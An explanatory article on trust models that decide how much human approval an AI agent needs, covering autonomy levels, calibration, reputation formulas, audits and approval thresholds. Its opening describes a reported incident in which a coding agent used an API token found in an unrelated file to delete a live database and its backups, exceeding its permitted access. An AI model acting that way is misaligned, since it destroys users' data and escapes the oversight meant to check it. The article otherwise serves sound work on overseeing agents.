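# Trust models that set an AI agent's autonomy from its confidence and track record

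## What a trust model estimates and what it decides

An AI agent is a program that produces text and also takes actions, such as editing files, running commands, sending messages or moving a robot's arm. People who deploy an agent usually let it take some actions alone and require a person's approval for others. A trust model is a procedure for deciding which actions need approval. It uses evidence about the agent to estimate how reliable the agent is on a given task, then uses the estimate to set how much approval the agent needs. Most of the evidence comes from the agent's track record and its stated confidence. The track record is the log of how the agent's past actions turned out, sorted by type of task. Stated confidence is the probability of success that the agent reports for its own action or task. Researchers have worked on such models since the 1990s, first for robots and office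 software and lately for agents that run on large language models.

A recent accident shows where such a model would sit. On April 24, 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the sequence as the company's founder, Jer Crane, described it. Cursor was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes do customers no harm, and it ran into a problem with a credential. In an unrelated file it found an API token, a digital key that lets one program command another. It used the token to send PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, an order to delete a block of storage. That storage belonged to the live database, and the backups went with it. Railway's setup asked for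 no confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds. (Railway later said it had restored the data.)

So there was no approval gate, the point where an action either goes ahead or waits for review by a person or an automated check. Suppose there had been one, run by a trust model (the numbers here are invented). The agent proposes the deletion and reports 90% confidence that it will fix the credential problem and harm nothing else. The log shows that 392 of the agent's 400 earlier actions went well. The model computes an estimate from these numbers, and the gate then lets the action go ahead, lets it go ahead and sends a report to a person who can undo it, or holds it until a reviewer approves.

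If all 400 actions were edits to test code, the agent's 98% success rate isn't a good reason to let it delete storage, because it has no record on that type of task. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Railway carried out the command it received, so scoring commands by whether they ran without an error would have counted the loss of the database as a success. Letting the agent act first and report afterwards does little good when the backups are deleted along with the original.

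A trust model that uses an agent's stated confidence needs it before the agent acts. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote "I guessed instead of verifying," but the database was already gone. Nobody knows what confidence Cursor would have reported beforehand.

### How far an agent may go

An autonomy level is how far an agent may go without a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An *operator* plans and does the work, and the agent helps on request, such as by completing a line of code. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* gives preferences and direction while the agent leads. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it cannot go on alone because it has failed or needs a password or approval for something consequential.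 An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. Consultant and approver are the easiest to confuse. When asked to write a report, an agent with a consultant asks what format the user wants, whereas an agent with an approver picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

Feng and colleagues mainly claim that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and can do so independently of its capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone all day on a narrow job. The PocketOS case fits this claim well. Crane wrote that the company was running the best model on sale, with explicit safety rules in the project's configuration. Neither the model nor the rules removed the agent's ability to delete.

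Capability does limit which levels of autonomy are sensible, though. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should be required to be more reliable as they are given more autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its output before anything happens. If the same agent runs alone, nobody catches its mistakes on the other 10%.

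Waiting for approval corresponds to the approver's role. None of the five levels is specific to acting and then reporting, but older numbered scales include it. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), an experiment in which participants supervised four agent teammates on a target-detection mission, used four steps from such a scale. Under "manual", the agents detected objects and the person identified them. Under "advice", the agents suggested an identification. Under "consent", they marked the target and the person confirmed or changed the mark. Under "veto", the mark stood unless the person changed it.

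All of these levels can be set as fixed permissions. Before an agent starts work, someone lists the actions that need approval, and the list stays the same however the agent performs. Under adaptive autonomy, the level changes while the system runs. *Let Me Take Over* (2021) sorts adaptive schemes by which aspect of autonomy changes, who changes it, how, why and when. The aspect may be the agent's permissions, the number of tasks it carries, or its access to information and to other agents. The trust models discussed here mostly adjust permissions during operation, based on a computed estimate. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* (2022) reduces adaptive autonomy to when and how to adapt. Many deployments will benefit from both fixed and adaptive rules, with a trust model governing routine edits and a fixed ceiling, a limit that no track record can raise, governing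 the deletion of live data.

### Three things called trust

In this field, "trust" can mean at least three things, and arguments go wrong when people confuse them. It can mean a person's attitude toward the agent, the agent's actual reliability (which exists whether or not anyone has measured it), or the number a trust model computes. For example, Crane could have felt sure of Cursor while its actual success rate at deleting the right storage was very low and a trust model, using irrelevant evidence, estimated that rate at 98%.

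The standard account of trust as an attitude is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust, but an operator can trust an autopilot and still have no time to switch it on. The paper also cites a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation, surprisingly, caught more of its failures than low scorers did when its reliability was constant (53.4% against 18.7%).

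Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust leads to over-reliance, which they call misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to under-reliance, or disuse. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time or to the system as a whole. A person who trusts an agent with test code but not with live data has high functional specificity. Sorting a track record by type of task is an attempt to give a trust model the same specificity.

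Part of Lee and See's account is a reason not to use trust models, or at least not to rely on them alone. People base trust on *performance* (what the automation has done), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). A track record covers only performance. Lee and See cite evidence from human relationships that trust based only on reliable performance is more fragile than trust based on understanding the other party's motives. A computed estimate is probably fragile in a similar way. Four hundred good outcomes are weak evidence about action 401 if the situation has changed and nobody knows why the first 400 went well.

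*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 robotics papers and proposes the term "computational trust" for the mathematics of trust. The term covers artificial trust, in which a machine judges another party, and natural trust, in which the machine estimates how far another party trusts it. In one example, a robot helping someone set a table learns that the person often drops dishes, so it offers to carry the dishes while the person fetches the cutlery. An approval gate applies the same kind of judgement to the agent.

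### Calibration and discrimination

Statisticians also use "calibration", but for stated probabilities rather than attitudes. An agent is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 80% of the actions it gives an 80% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the agent's confidence ranks successes above failures, whatever its absolute level. A made-up case shows the difference. Two agents each state their confidence in the same ten database changes, seven of which succeed.

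| Change | Outcome | Agent A's confidence | Agent B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | success | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | success | 80% | 90% |
| 4 | success | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | failure | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | success | 60% | 90% |
| 7 | success | 60% | 90% |
| 8 | success | 60% | 90% |
| 9 | failure | 60% | 80% |
| 10 | failure | 60% | 80% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) measures calibration by grouping predictions by stated confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and actual success rate, weighted by the group's share of the predictions. Suppose agent A said 80% five times and was right four times, and said 60% five times and was right three times. Both gaps are zero, so its ECE is a perfect 0. Agent B said 90% seven times and succeeded every time, a gap of 0.1. It said 80% three times and failed every time, a gap of 0.8. Its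 ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, which is very poor. The result depends on how predictions are grouped. If all ten of B's predictions were in one group, its ECE would fall to 0.17, because its underconfidence on the successes would offset some of its overconfidence on the failures.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Seven successes and three failures make 21 pairs. Agent B had higher confidence in the success in all 21, for an AUROC of 1. Agent A had higher confidence in the success in 8 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 3, for an AUROC of 13/21, or about 0.62. An agent that reported 70% confidence every time would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of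 0.5.

The *Brier score* tries to capture both properties in one number. Code success as 1 and failure as 0, subtract the outcome from the stated confidence, square the difference and average over all predictions. Lower is better. Agent A's squares are 0.04 four times, 0.64 once, 0.16 three times and 0.36 twice, which sum to 2.00, so its score is 0.200. Agent B's are 0.01 seven times and 0.64 three times, which sum to 1.99, for a score of 0.199. Two agents with opposite strengths come out almost level. The Brier score is still useful, because it is a proper scoring rule: an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. But it cannot tell a buyer which of these two agents is on offer. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract both the Brier score and the ECE from 1, so that higher is better throughout.)

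This difference matters for an approval gate. A gate that lets B's 90% actions through and holds its 80% actions would stop all three failures and delay nothing that works. No threshold does this for A. Letting A's 80% actions through admits one failure, and holding the rest delays three changes that would have worked. But taking B's numbers at face value is dangerous, because a gate that required 75% confidence would let all of B's actions through. Someone has to compare B's confidence with its track record before setting the threshold.

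Real agents have improved more consistently in calibration than in discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, asking each agent to rate its confidence after finishing each task. Calibration was noticeably better in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with refunds and bookings. It had not generally improved on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for a general assistant, and was worse in some of the newest models. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, and dropping them improved the calibration figures. An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. A company's own log of successes and failures can contain the same kind of error.

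### From trusting agents to language models

Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), set out a mathematics of trust simple enough to build into an artificial agent, including a value for trust in a particular situation and a threshold for cooperating. Marsh wanted a tool for precise discussion and preferred "to be obviously wrong rather than imprecise." The agents in Marsh's testbed judged one another. A separate line of work on robots and spacecraft, called adjustable autonomy, dealt with handing control back and forth between machines and people. In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (1998), Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues noted that designers usually fix a system's autonomy in advance, and proposed letting a user, another system or the machine itself change it during operation. A radio signal to Mars and back can take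 40 minutes, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover over long distances, and a small crew doesn't have time to do it. They also argued that a rover that can call for help is simpler to build than one that must handle everything.

Office software agents faced a milder form of the same problem. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) lists the rules that earlier researchers had tried: hand over control when the expected benefit is greater, uncertainty is high, a mistake could do serious harm, or the agent lacks the ability. The paper's own system gave each member of a research group an agent called Friday, which had to judge, among other things, whether its user would make a meeting on time. A single handover failed badly when the user did not answer, so Friday planned sequences, such as trying to decide, postponing the meeting, and only then asking.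 It ran for more than six months, and users wanted fixed constraints on top of its judgement. Work on language-model agents also uses both human limits and automated judgement. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) holds that agents earn trust through consistent performance and that a human authority must approve and document any rise in autonomy, while *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) converts a trust score among cooperating agents into revocable permissions. Friday's confidence figures came from an explicit probability model that its designers had written, whereas a language model will produce a percentage whenever a prompt asks for one, whether or not it reflects the model's chance of success.

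## Estimating reliability from past outcomes and stated confidence

### Early formulas for trust

Marsh's 1994 model uses judgements rather than counts. An agent, *x*, decides whether to rely on another agent, *y*, using trust values that range from −1, complete distrust, to just below +1. Marsh excludes +1 because it would mean blind trust, which involves no weighing of evidence. Basic trust is *x*'s disposition toward agents in general, and general trust is how far *x* trusts *y* overall. Situational trust is how far *x* trusts *y* with the job at hand. For example, Marsh would trust a brother to drive to the airport but not to fly the plane.

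Situational trust is a product:

situational trust = utility × importance × estimated general trust

Utility is what *x* stands to gain, and importance is how much the job matters to *x*. A "realist" agent estimates general trust by averaging its trust in *y* over similar past situations, while an optimist takes the highest past value and a pessimist the lowest. The agent then calculates a cooperation threshold, which in the simplest version is the perceived risk divided by *y*'s perceived competence and multiplied by importance. If utility is 0.8, importance 0.5 and estimated general trust 0.9, situational trust is their product, 0.36. With a risk of 0.2 and a competence of 0.8, the threshold is 0.125, so *x* cooperates because situational trust is above the threshold.

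Marsh admits several flaws. Two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, so an agent can end up with positive trust in a partner it distrusts when the situation has negative utility. A trust value of 0 may mean that *x* has never met *y*, or that good and bad experiences have cancelled out. Importance also appears on both sides of the comparison, so whenever it is above zero it drops out and has no effect on the decision. (Marsh offers another threshold for urgent jobs, which falls as importance rises, and there it does matter.)

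A bigger problem for an approval gate is that nobody can check these values against outcomes. Marsh informally describes a general trust of 0.9 as a 90% probability that *x* will behave as if it trusts *y*, so it does not forecast how often *y* will succeed. *And so, to Calculations*, Marsh's later plain-language chapter on the model, suggests raising trust slightly after a good experience and cutting it much faster after a bad one, but leaves the amounts to the designer.

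Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues, in *A Computational Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions based on Confidence and Reputation*, tie trust more closely to a record. In their model a manager agent hires a contractor agent. "Confidence" here is the manager's belief about the contractor, drawn from their own past dealings, and has nothing to do with how sure the contractor is of itself. "Reputation" is what other agents report. The manager averages the two, and the weight on its own experience is the number of past dealings divided by some minimum number, up to a limit of 1. If the minimum is 50 and the two have dealt with each other ten times, confidence gets a weight of 0.2 and reputation 0.8. (The printed formula has "max" where this explanation needs "min".)

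Trust is then 1 minus the largest loss the manager should expect. In a case adapted from their worked example, a contract sets a term at a value worth 0.4 to the manager on a scale from 0 to 1. Past contracts imply a 95% chance that the actual outcome will be worth between 0.3 less and 0.1 more than that. The largest loss in that range is 0.3, so trust is 0.7. As trust rises, the manager writes fewer terms into the contract, much as an approval gate stops requiring approval for routine actions. Ramchurn and colleagues had no time to simulate the model, so the paper has no evidence on whether it works.

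### Counting successes and failures

The simplest way to get a checkable estimate is to count. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method for rating buyers and sellers in online markets such as eBay, and it carries over directly to an agent's log. It uses the beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1 that is higher where a rate is more plausible. Before any evidence the curve is flat, meaning that every rate is equally plausible. This is the uniform prior. After *r* successes and *s* failures the curve becomes Beta(*r* + 1, *s* + 1), and its mean is

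(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the agent's record. An agent that has succeeded in 48 of 50 tasks has a Beta(49, 3) posterior, with a mean of 49/52, or about 0.94.

The mean leaves out how much evidence there is, and the width of the curve supplies it. A cautious trust model can use a lower bound, such as the rate that the agent's true reliability has only a 5% chance of falling below. For 48 out of 50 it is about 0.88. The bound moves a lot with the length of the record, even when the raw success rate stays at 96%:

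| Record | Mean | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 25 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 48 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 480 of 500 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The curve also distinguishes cases that Marsh represents with the same value, 0. A new agent and an agent with 50 successes and 50 failures both have a mean of 0.5, but the new agent's curve is flat and the experienced agent's has a narrow peak.

High reliability takes a long record to establish. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would complete *n* independent tasks without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 tasks. So it takes 299 successes and no failures to support a claim of 99% reliability at 95% confidence. A claim of 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 successes and no failures. (The Beta model with a uniform prior needs one fewer in each case, because of the imaginary success.) If the agent fails once, the 99% claim requires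 473 tasks instead of 299.

These figures are the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact limit on an error rate given a number of trials. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, used the bound to decide when small language models could answer multiple-choice questions without a person. The study covered eleven models and two tests, with 200 questions per test set aside for fitting. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 8.1% of the school science questions wrong when it answered nearly all of them alone. Even so, the 200 questions were too few to certify an error rate below 10%, partly because of a correction for choosing among several thresholds.

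These calculations assume that tasks are independent, but an agent's tasks often aren't. If an agent makes 50 edits to one file in an afternoon, a single misunderstanding can spoil all of them, and 50 successes may only show that it understood that file. Records of self-driving cars show how much this can matter. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) analysed 479 disengagements, cases where a car left autonomous mode, from four companies' road tests in California. When the analysis treated disengagements as independent, Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. But the monthly counts were about twice as variable as independence would predict, and once the analysis corrected for this, the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero.

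The self-driving data included mileage, which can serve as a denominator. Pan and colleagues point out that many collections of AI incidents have no denominator, so nobody can calculate rates from them. A company that logs its agent's failures but not its total number of actions has the same problem.

### Old results and narrow categories

A long record is useful only if the agent has not changed. Jøsang and Ismail account for change with a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. After each new result, the model multiplies the old counts of successes and failures by λ, then adds the new result. All results count equally when λ is 1, and only the latest counts when λ is 0.

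If an agent succeeds 25 times and then fails five times in a row, its estimated reliability falls only from 0.96 to 0.81 when nothing is forgotten. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, it falls from 0.91 to 0.56. This larger drop makes the estimate much more useful for an approval gate.

Discounting old results caps how much evidence the model can hold. The total weight of all past results can't exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 tasks when λ is 0.9. Even for an agent that never fails, the estimated reliability can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. Holding the equivalent of the 299 successes needed for 99% requires a λ of about 0.997. Building up that much weight then takes more than 750 successes in a row, and a result from 230 tasks ago still counts half as much as a new one. A trust model that uses only the log therefore can't both react quickly to change and support very high reliability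 estimates.

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes ParetoBandit, a system that sends each query to one of several language models. It gives older results less weight so that it can follow changes in quality and price. This forgetting suits gradual change, but a new model version is a sudden change, and Pan and colleagues hold that evidence about an earlier configuration may no longer be valid.

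Choosing how finely to sort the record poses a similar dilemma. Narrow categories keep out irrelevant successes, but each one holds less evidence. Splitting 400 actions evenly into 20 types leaves 20 of each, and an agent that succeeded at all 20 actions of one type has a 5% lower bound of only 0.87 on its reliability for that type. Marsh also noticed that averaging over similar situations gives a more relevant estimate, but that an agent that hasn't known its partner for long has few such situations to average.

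A compromise is to start from the broad record and shift toward the narrow one as it grows, just as Ramchurn and colleagues shift from reputation to direct experience. But the blended estimate can hide a worrying failure rate on one kind of task behind successes on easier ones. Suppose an agent has a 98% success rate overall but has failed three of its first ten database migrations. If the narrow record needs at least 50 tasks to get full weight, the ten migrations get a weight of 0.2, and the blended estimate is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.98, or 0.92.

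### Correcting stated confidence with the record

A count of past outcomes gives every action of the same type the same reliability estimate. The agent's stated confidence might distinguish between these actions, since the agent may have noticed, for example, that one migration is harder than the last. But language models are often overconfident, so a trust model shouldn't use stated confidence unadjusted. It can use past outcomes to recalibrate the agent's stated confidence.

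The most direct method is to look up how often the agent succeeded when it reported similar confidence. Suppose the agent has reported confidence near 90% for 200 past actions, and 140 of them succeeded. The next time it reports 90%, the trust model uses 70%. In effect, this treats actions reported at 90% as a category with its own track record, so the Beta model applies here as well. With 140 successes and 60 failures, it gives a mean of 0.70 and a 5% lower bound of 0.64.

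Separate categories for 90%, 80% and so on each need plenty of data. Platt scaling needs less because it fits one curve to the whole record. It converts the stated confidence *c* into log-odds, log(*c* / (1 − *c*)), multiplies this by a slope *a*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result back into a probability. The values of *a* and *b* are the ones that make the logged successes and failures most likely. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = −0.47, for example, 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 70% and 60% becomes 44%. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) fits such a curve to the verdicts of an automatic checker and recommends it for programming tasks, where the result is pass or fail.

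Shen reports a real case much like the invented one. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the fitted curve for Qwen2.5-14B lowered a stated confidence of 100% to 94%, and one of 90% to just under 70%. The model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence and stated 90% confidence in it. The corrected figure was just below the threshold for answering alone, so the system deferred to a person.

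The constant *b* is important. A simpler method, temperature scaling, adjusts only the slope, which can lower an overconfident figure toward 50% but never below it. It therefore cannot fully correct a model that always states more than 50% confidence and is usually wrong. Gemma3-1B, which got about a quarter of the science questions right, had an expected calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling cut it to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. A third method, isotonic regression, fits a series of rising steps instead of a smooth curve. It calibrated about as well as Platt scaling in Shen's tests, but it merged an average of 20 distinct confidence levels into about five, which leaves fewer options for setting an approval threshold.

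None of these methods can create discrimination. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps the agent's actions in the same order as its stated confidence did, so it doesn't change the AUROC, which depends only on that order. Agent A in the earlier table reported 80% confidence for four successes and one failure. A correction would give all five the same new number, so no threshold could let the successes through and stop the failure. Shen proves more generally that any set of answers a threshold can select after such a correction could have been selected before it with a different threshold.

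For example, Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, and Platt scaling reduced its calibration error from 0.068 to 0.051. But its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence barely helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When stated confidence carries no information, the best slope for Platt scaling is zero, and every action is assigned the overall success rate. A trust model that uses these estimates then relies only on the agent's track record.

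Better discrimination requires additional information. *Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on quick uncertainty estimates for language models, includes a baseline that fits the same kind of regression to both stated confidence and response length. The type of task also provides information. If the statements an agent makes with 90% confidence are correct 95% of the time for test edits and 60% of the time for migrations, fitting a separate curve to each task type will rank the edits above the migrations, even though the agent reported the same confidence for both.

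Fitting separate curves again leaves few records for each one. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared one curve for all samples of a task with separate curves for clusters of similar samples. They tested 14 models and took confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to pieces of their output, not from stated percentages. Separate curves worked better, clearly for code changes requested by a reviewer and less clearly for repairing bugs and security holes. Lin and colleagues avoided isotonic regression and simple binning because both tend to overfit datasets of the size usual in software engineering.

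Shen found that calibration also depends on whose record is used to fit the temperature. Using one temperature for all models and both tests left an average calibration error of 0.157. Fitting a separate temperature for each test reduced the error only to 0.155, but fitting one for each combination of model and test reduced it to 0.072. The evidence covers only two multiple-choice tests, but it is a reason not to correct one agent's confidence with another agent's log.

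### Outcomes that nobody checks

Every method so far assumes that the log records what happened. This is roughly true while a person reviews each action, but once the trust model lifts the review, many failures go unrecorded. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 unreviewed actions, 50 of them fail, and customers complain about ten. If the log counts silence as success, it shows a 99% success rate when the true rate is 95%. The Beta model makes the problem worse, because with 1,000 results its 5% lower bound is 98%, which is still well above the true rate. The agent then qualifies for even less review, and even fewer failures are recorded. Jøsang and Ismail mention the same weakness in online markets, where many people never leave feedback and bad feedback is especially hard to get.

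An agent's track record does not show whether the actions that reviewers rejected would have worked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as having to evaluate a new system with data that the old decision system produced. Bail is a standard example, because a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them.

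The reviewer can also distort the outcomes that do get recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that the problem gets worse when the decision-maker has information that the record lacks. For example, a reviewer might approve a deletion only after asking colleagues whether anyone still uses the storage. Approved deletions would then nearly always go well, giving the agent an excellent record that partly reflects the reviewer's checks. If the trust model removes the reviewer on the basis of that record, it also removes the checks that produced the good results.

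One way to handle missing outcomes is to assume them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier work that counts a case as a bad outcome when several decision-makers consistently reject it. This takes no extra reviewer time, but if the reviewers share a groundless fear of some safe action, the method counts their rejections as evidence against the agent.

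Random audits are a sounder remedy. Someone checks a random sample of the actions that went ahead without review. If each action has a 5% chance of being audited, each failure found counts as 20, to account for failures among the actions nobody checked. If auditors check 50 out of 1,000 actions and find two failures, the estimate is 40 failures in all. The sample size is 50, not 1,000, so the result is again 48 out of 50, with a lower bound of about 88%. To support 99% reliability with 5% audits, an agent needs 299 audits without a failure, which means about 6,000 unreviewed actions. For 99.9%, it needs about 60,000.

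*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete procedure from such audits. An expert checks every decision whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share of those above it, and the system adjusts the threshold after each failure found. Suppose the goal is to let no more than 10% of all errors escape, and the random share is 5%. A failure found by a random check then raises the threshold by 17 steps, because many others like it probably went unchecked, while a failure found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. The system can also use the audited outcomes to recalibrate the confidence scores as it runs, which reduced the amount of auditing in most of the experiments. The guarantee on errors holds even if the scores are meaningless, although the system then audits many more decisions.

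The guarantee is weak when failures are rare. In the basic method, the gap between the target and the actual share of escaped errors is at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, where η is the step size and γ is the random share. If both are 0.05, this limit is 40 divided by the number of errors, so the gap is at most one percentage point with 4,000 errors but could be 100 points with 40, which is no guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues offer a version for rare errors that instead limits escaped errors as a share of all decisions. This target is easier to meet, and an agent that seldom fails could meet it even if all its failures escape.

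They also assume the auditor is always right. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) notes that human audits can be noisy and vary between reviewers. It recommends storing the probability of each audit with its result, because that probability is needed to work out later how many unchecked actions each audited one represents.

### Rare disasters and harder tasks

A success rate gives every failure the same weight. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and say that severity in AI agents is commonly heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Two agents can each have a 98% record even if one's failures are typos in comments and the other's are deletions of customer data. Sorting failures by severity helps to tell them apart, but estimating the rate of severe failures takes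 a large sample. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in 10,000 actions, at 95% confidence, takes almost 30,000 actions without one. Random audits don't help, because they will nearly always select something harmless.

Engineers use accelerated testing to find rare failures in machines, and Pan and colleagues recommend it for agents. Testers run far more tasks than normal use would produce, feed in corrupted or hostile inputs, or make the agent's tools fail. For a coding agent, this could mean planting a powerful credential in an unrelated file and seeing whether the agent uses it. Such tests can reveal in an afternoon a dangerous behaviour that might take years to show up in a log. But they take a lot of work to design, and they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how often ordinary work contains a comparable trap.

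The other gap is between easy tasks and important ones. Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in, and recount an attempt by three men to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of the men had good ratings, which they had earned by rating each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

An agent's record can mislead even without such a plan, because its results on easy tasks may be a poor guide to its results on hard ones. Shen took thresholds that kept errors below 20% on the science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on TruthfulQA cut Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over because its confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Recalibrating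 also required results from the harder test, which an agent with only an easy record doesn't have.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to transactions of higher value, so that many trivial ones can't dominate the estimate. For the invented agent with 392 successes in 400 test edits, a weight of 0.01 per edit lowers the estimate from 0.98 to 0.82. That's more sensible, but 0.01 is a guess, and 0.82 is still strangely high for an agent that has never deleted any storage. Weighting limits how much easy work contributes, but it doesn't make that work evidence of how the agent would handle hard work.

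Direct evidence has to come from the high-stakes task itself, either with a reviewer approving each attempt or on a copy of the system where failure does no damage. Both methods are slow. A small company may not delete 299 blocks of storage in its lifetime, so the track record for such actions may never be long enough to justify an estimate of 99% reliability.

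## Turning an estimate into an approval rule

### When review pays

Whether an action should wait for a reviewer depends not only on the reliability estimate, say 0.94, but also on how much harm a failure would do, how much time and money a review takes, and how many failures the reviewer catches.

Let *p* be the estimated reliability, *L* the loss from a failure, *c* the cost of a review and *d* the share of failures that the reviewer catches and prevents. If the action goes ahead without review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With review, it is *c* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*L*, because the reviewer misses some failures. Review is therefore worth its cost when

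*d*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Solving for *p* gives the approval threshold, the reliability above which the action should go ahead without review:

1 − *c*/(*dL*)

Suppose a review costs $5 and a failure costs $200. If the reviewer catches every failure, the threshold is 1 − 5/200, or 0.975. If the reviewer catches half of them, it is 1 − 5/100, or 0.95.

The weaker reviewer lowers the threshold but doesn't make the action safer. An action that is 96% reliable has an expected loss of $8. A perfect reviewer would prevent that loss for $5, so the gate should hold the action. The weaker reviewer would save only $4 for the same $5, so the gate should let the action through, even though its expected loss is still $8. With a reviewer who catches one failure in ten, the threshold drops to 0.75, and the gate could let through actions that lose almost $50 on average. At that point the company should find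 a better reviewer, make failures cheaper or forbid the action.

The formula also leaves out good actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake. If a successful action is worth $20 and the reviewer wrongly blocks one good action in ten, each review costs almost $2 more. The threshold for a reviewer who catches every failure then falls from 0.975 to about 0.965.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the version with a perfect reviewer to Chow's 1970 rule for classifiers that can decline to answer. If declining costs a fraction λ of what a wrong answer costs, the classifier should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ. In the example above, λ is 5/200. In later work on "learning to defer", which accounts for the expert's mistakes, the agent hands a case over when its expected loss is greater than the expert's plus the cost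 of asking.

The most uncertain cases therefore aren't always the ones to send to a reviewer. Suppose an agent proposes two database migrations, each with 90% reliability. A reviewer would catch 90% of mistakes in the first, because they are obvious from the code, but only 10% in the second, which depends on undocumented behaviour. Review saves $18 on average for the first and $2 for the second, so only the first is worth a $5 review. The second needs some other protection, such as a trial run on a copy of the database.

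### Irreversible actions and short records

The loss from a failure varies far more between actions than the cost of a review does. Someone can undo a bad edit in a minute, but losing a customer database could end a company. The table keeps the cost of a review at $5. Its last column shows how many successes without a failure would support the first threshold at 95% confidence.

| Cost of a failure | Threshold if the reviewer catches every failure | Threshold if the reviewer catches half | Successes needed |
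|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| $200 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 119 |
| $2,000 | 0.9975 | 0.995 | 1,197 |
| $20,000 | 0.99975 | 0.9995 | 11,982 |

For the most damaging failures, the formula in effect always requires approval, because no small company will log almost 12,000 deletions of live data. A fixed ceiling on autonomy has the same effect and is less vulnerable to errors. If a trust model mistakenly counted test edits as evidence about deletions, it could compute a reliability of 0.9998 and allow deletions without approval, but a ceiling would still require it.

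Making an action reversible moves it up the table. If a cloud host keeps deleted storage for a week, a mistaken deletion may take an hour to fix instead of destroying a business, as long as someone notices in time. Making actions reversible is often a better use of effort than making the trust model more accurate.

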